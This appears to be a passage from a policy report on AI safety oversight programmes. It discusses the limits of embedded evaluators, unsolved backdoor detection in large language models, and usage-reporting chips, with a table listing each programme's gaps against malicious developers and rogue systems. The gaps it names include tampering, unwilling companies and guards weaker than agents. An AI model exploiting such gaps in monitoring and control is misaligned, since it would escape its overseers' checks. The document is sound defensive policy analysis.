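Embedded evaluators can work only at a company that lets them in. Most of the programmes have the same limitation and would do little about a developer who deliberately builds a harmful system. TrojAI, the American programme on finding backdoors, has published its final report but did not solve the problem for large language models. None of the programmes described here has tested the controls meant to stop a malicious insider.

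The Singapore Consensus calls for chips that can produce trustworthy statements about who is running what, where and on what scale, without revealing the model itself. This research might eventually let regulators check some of an uncooperative developer's claims without trusting the developer. Engineers would first have to show that the owner of the chips cannot falsify the statements. Even then, regulators could not use this method to check a developer who uses older chips.

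| Programme or line of research | Misuse and malicious developers | Rogue systems | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's safeguard tests | Measure how hard safeguards are to defeat | Test how agents behave before release | Developers who refuse access to a hosted model |
| Frontier Model Forum | Compares safeguards against biological misuse | Little in its brief on biology | Companies that are not members |
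| Open-weight safety | Filters data and tries to erase dangerous knowledge | Little, since anyone can run an agent without isolation | Attackers with enough data and computing power |
| DNA screening | Can stop dangerous orders | Can stop an agent's orders too | Suppliers that do not screen |
| Faster patching and Safeguarded AI | Make software harder to attack | Make software harder to attack | Stolen passwords; slow installation |
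| Alignment Project and Alignment Research Center | Little | Main purpose | Results that hold for future models |
| Scientist AI | Could also block harmful requests | Main purpose | A guard as capable as the agent |
| Embedded evaluators | May find a hidden purpose at a willing company | Can study training and internal use | Unwilling companies; rare failures |
| Chips that report their use | Could expose some hidden training | Could reveal some unauthorised computing | Tampering; older chips |
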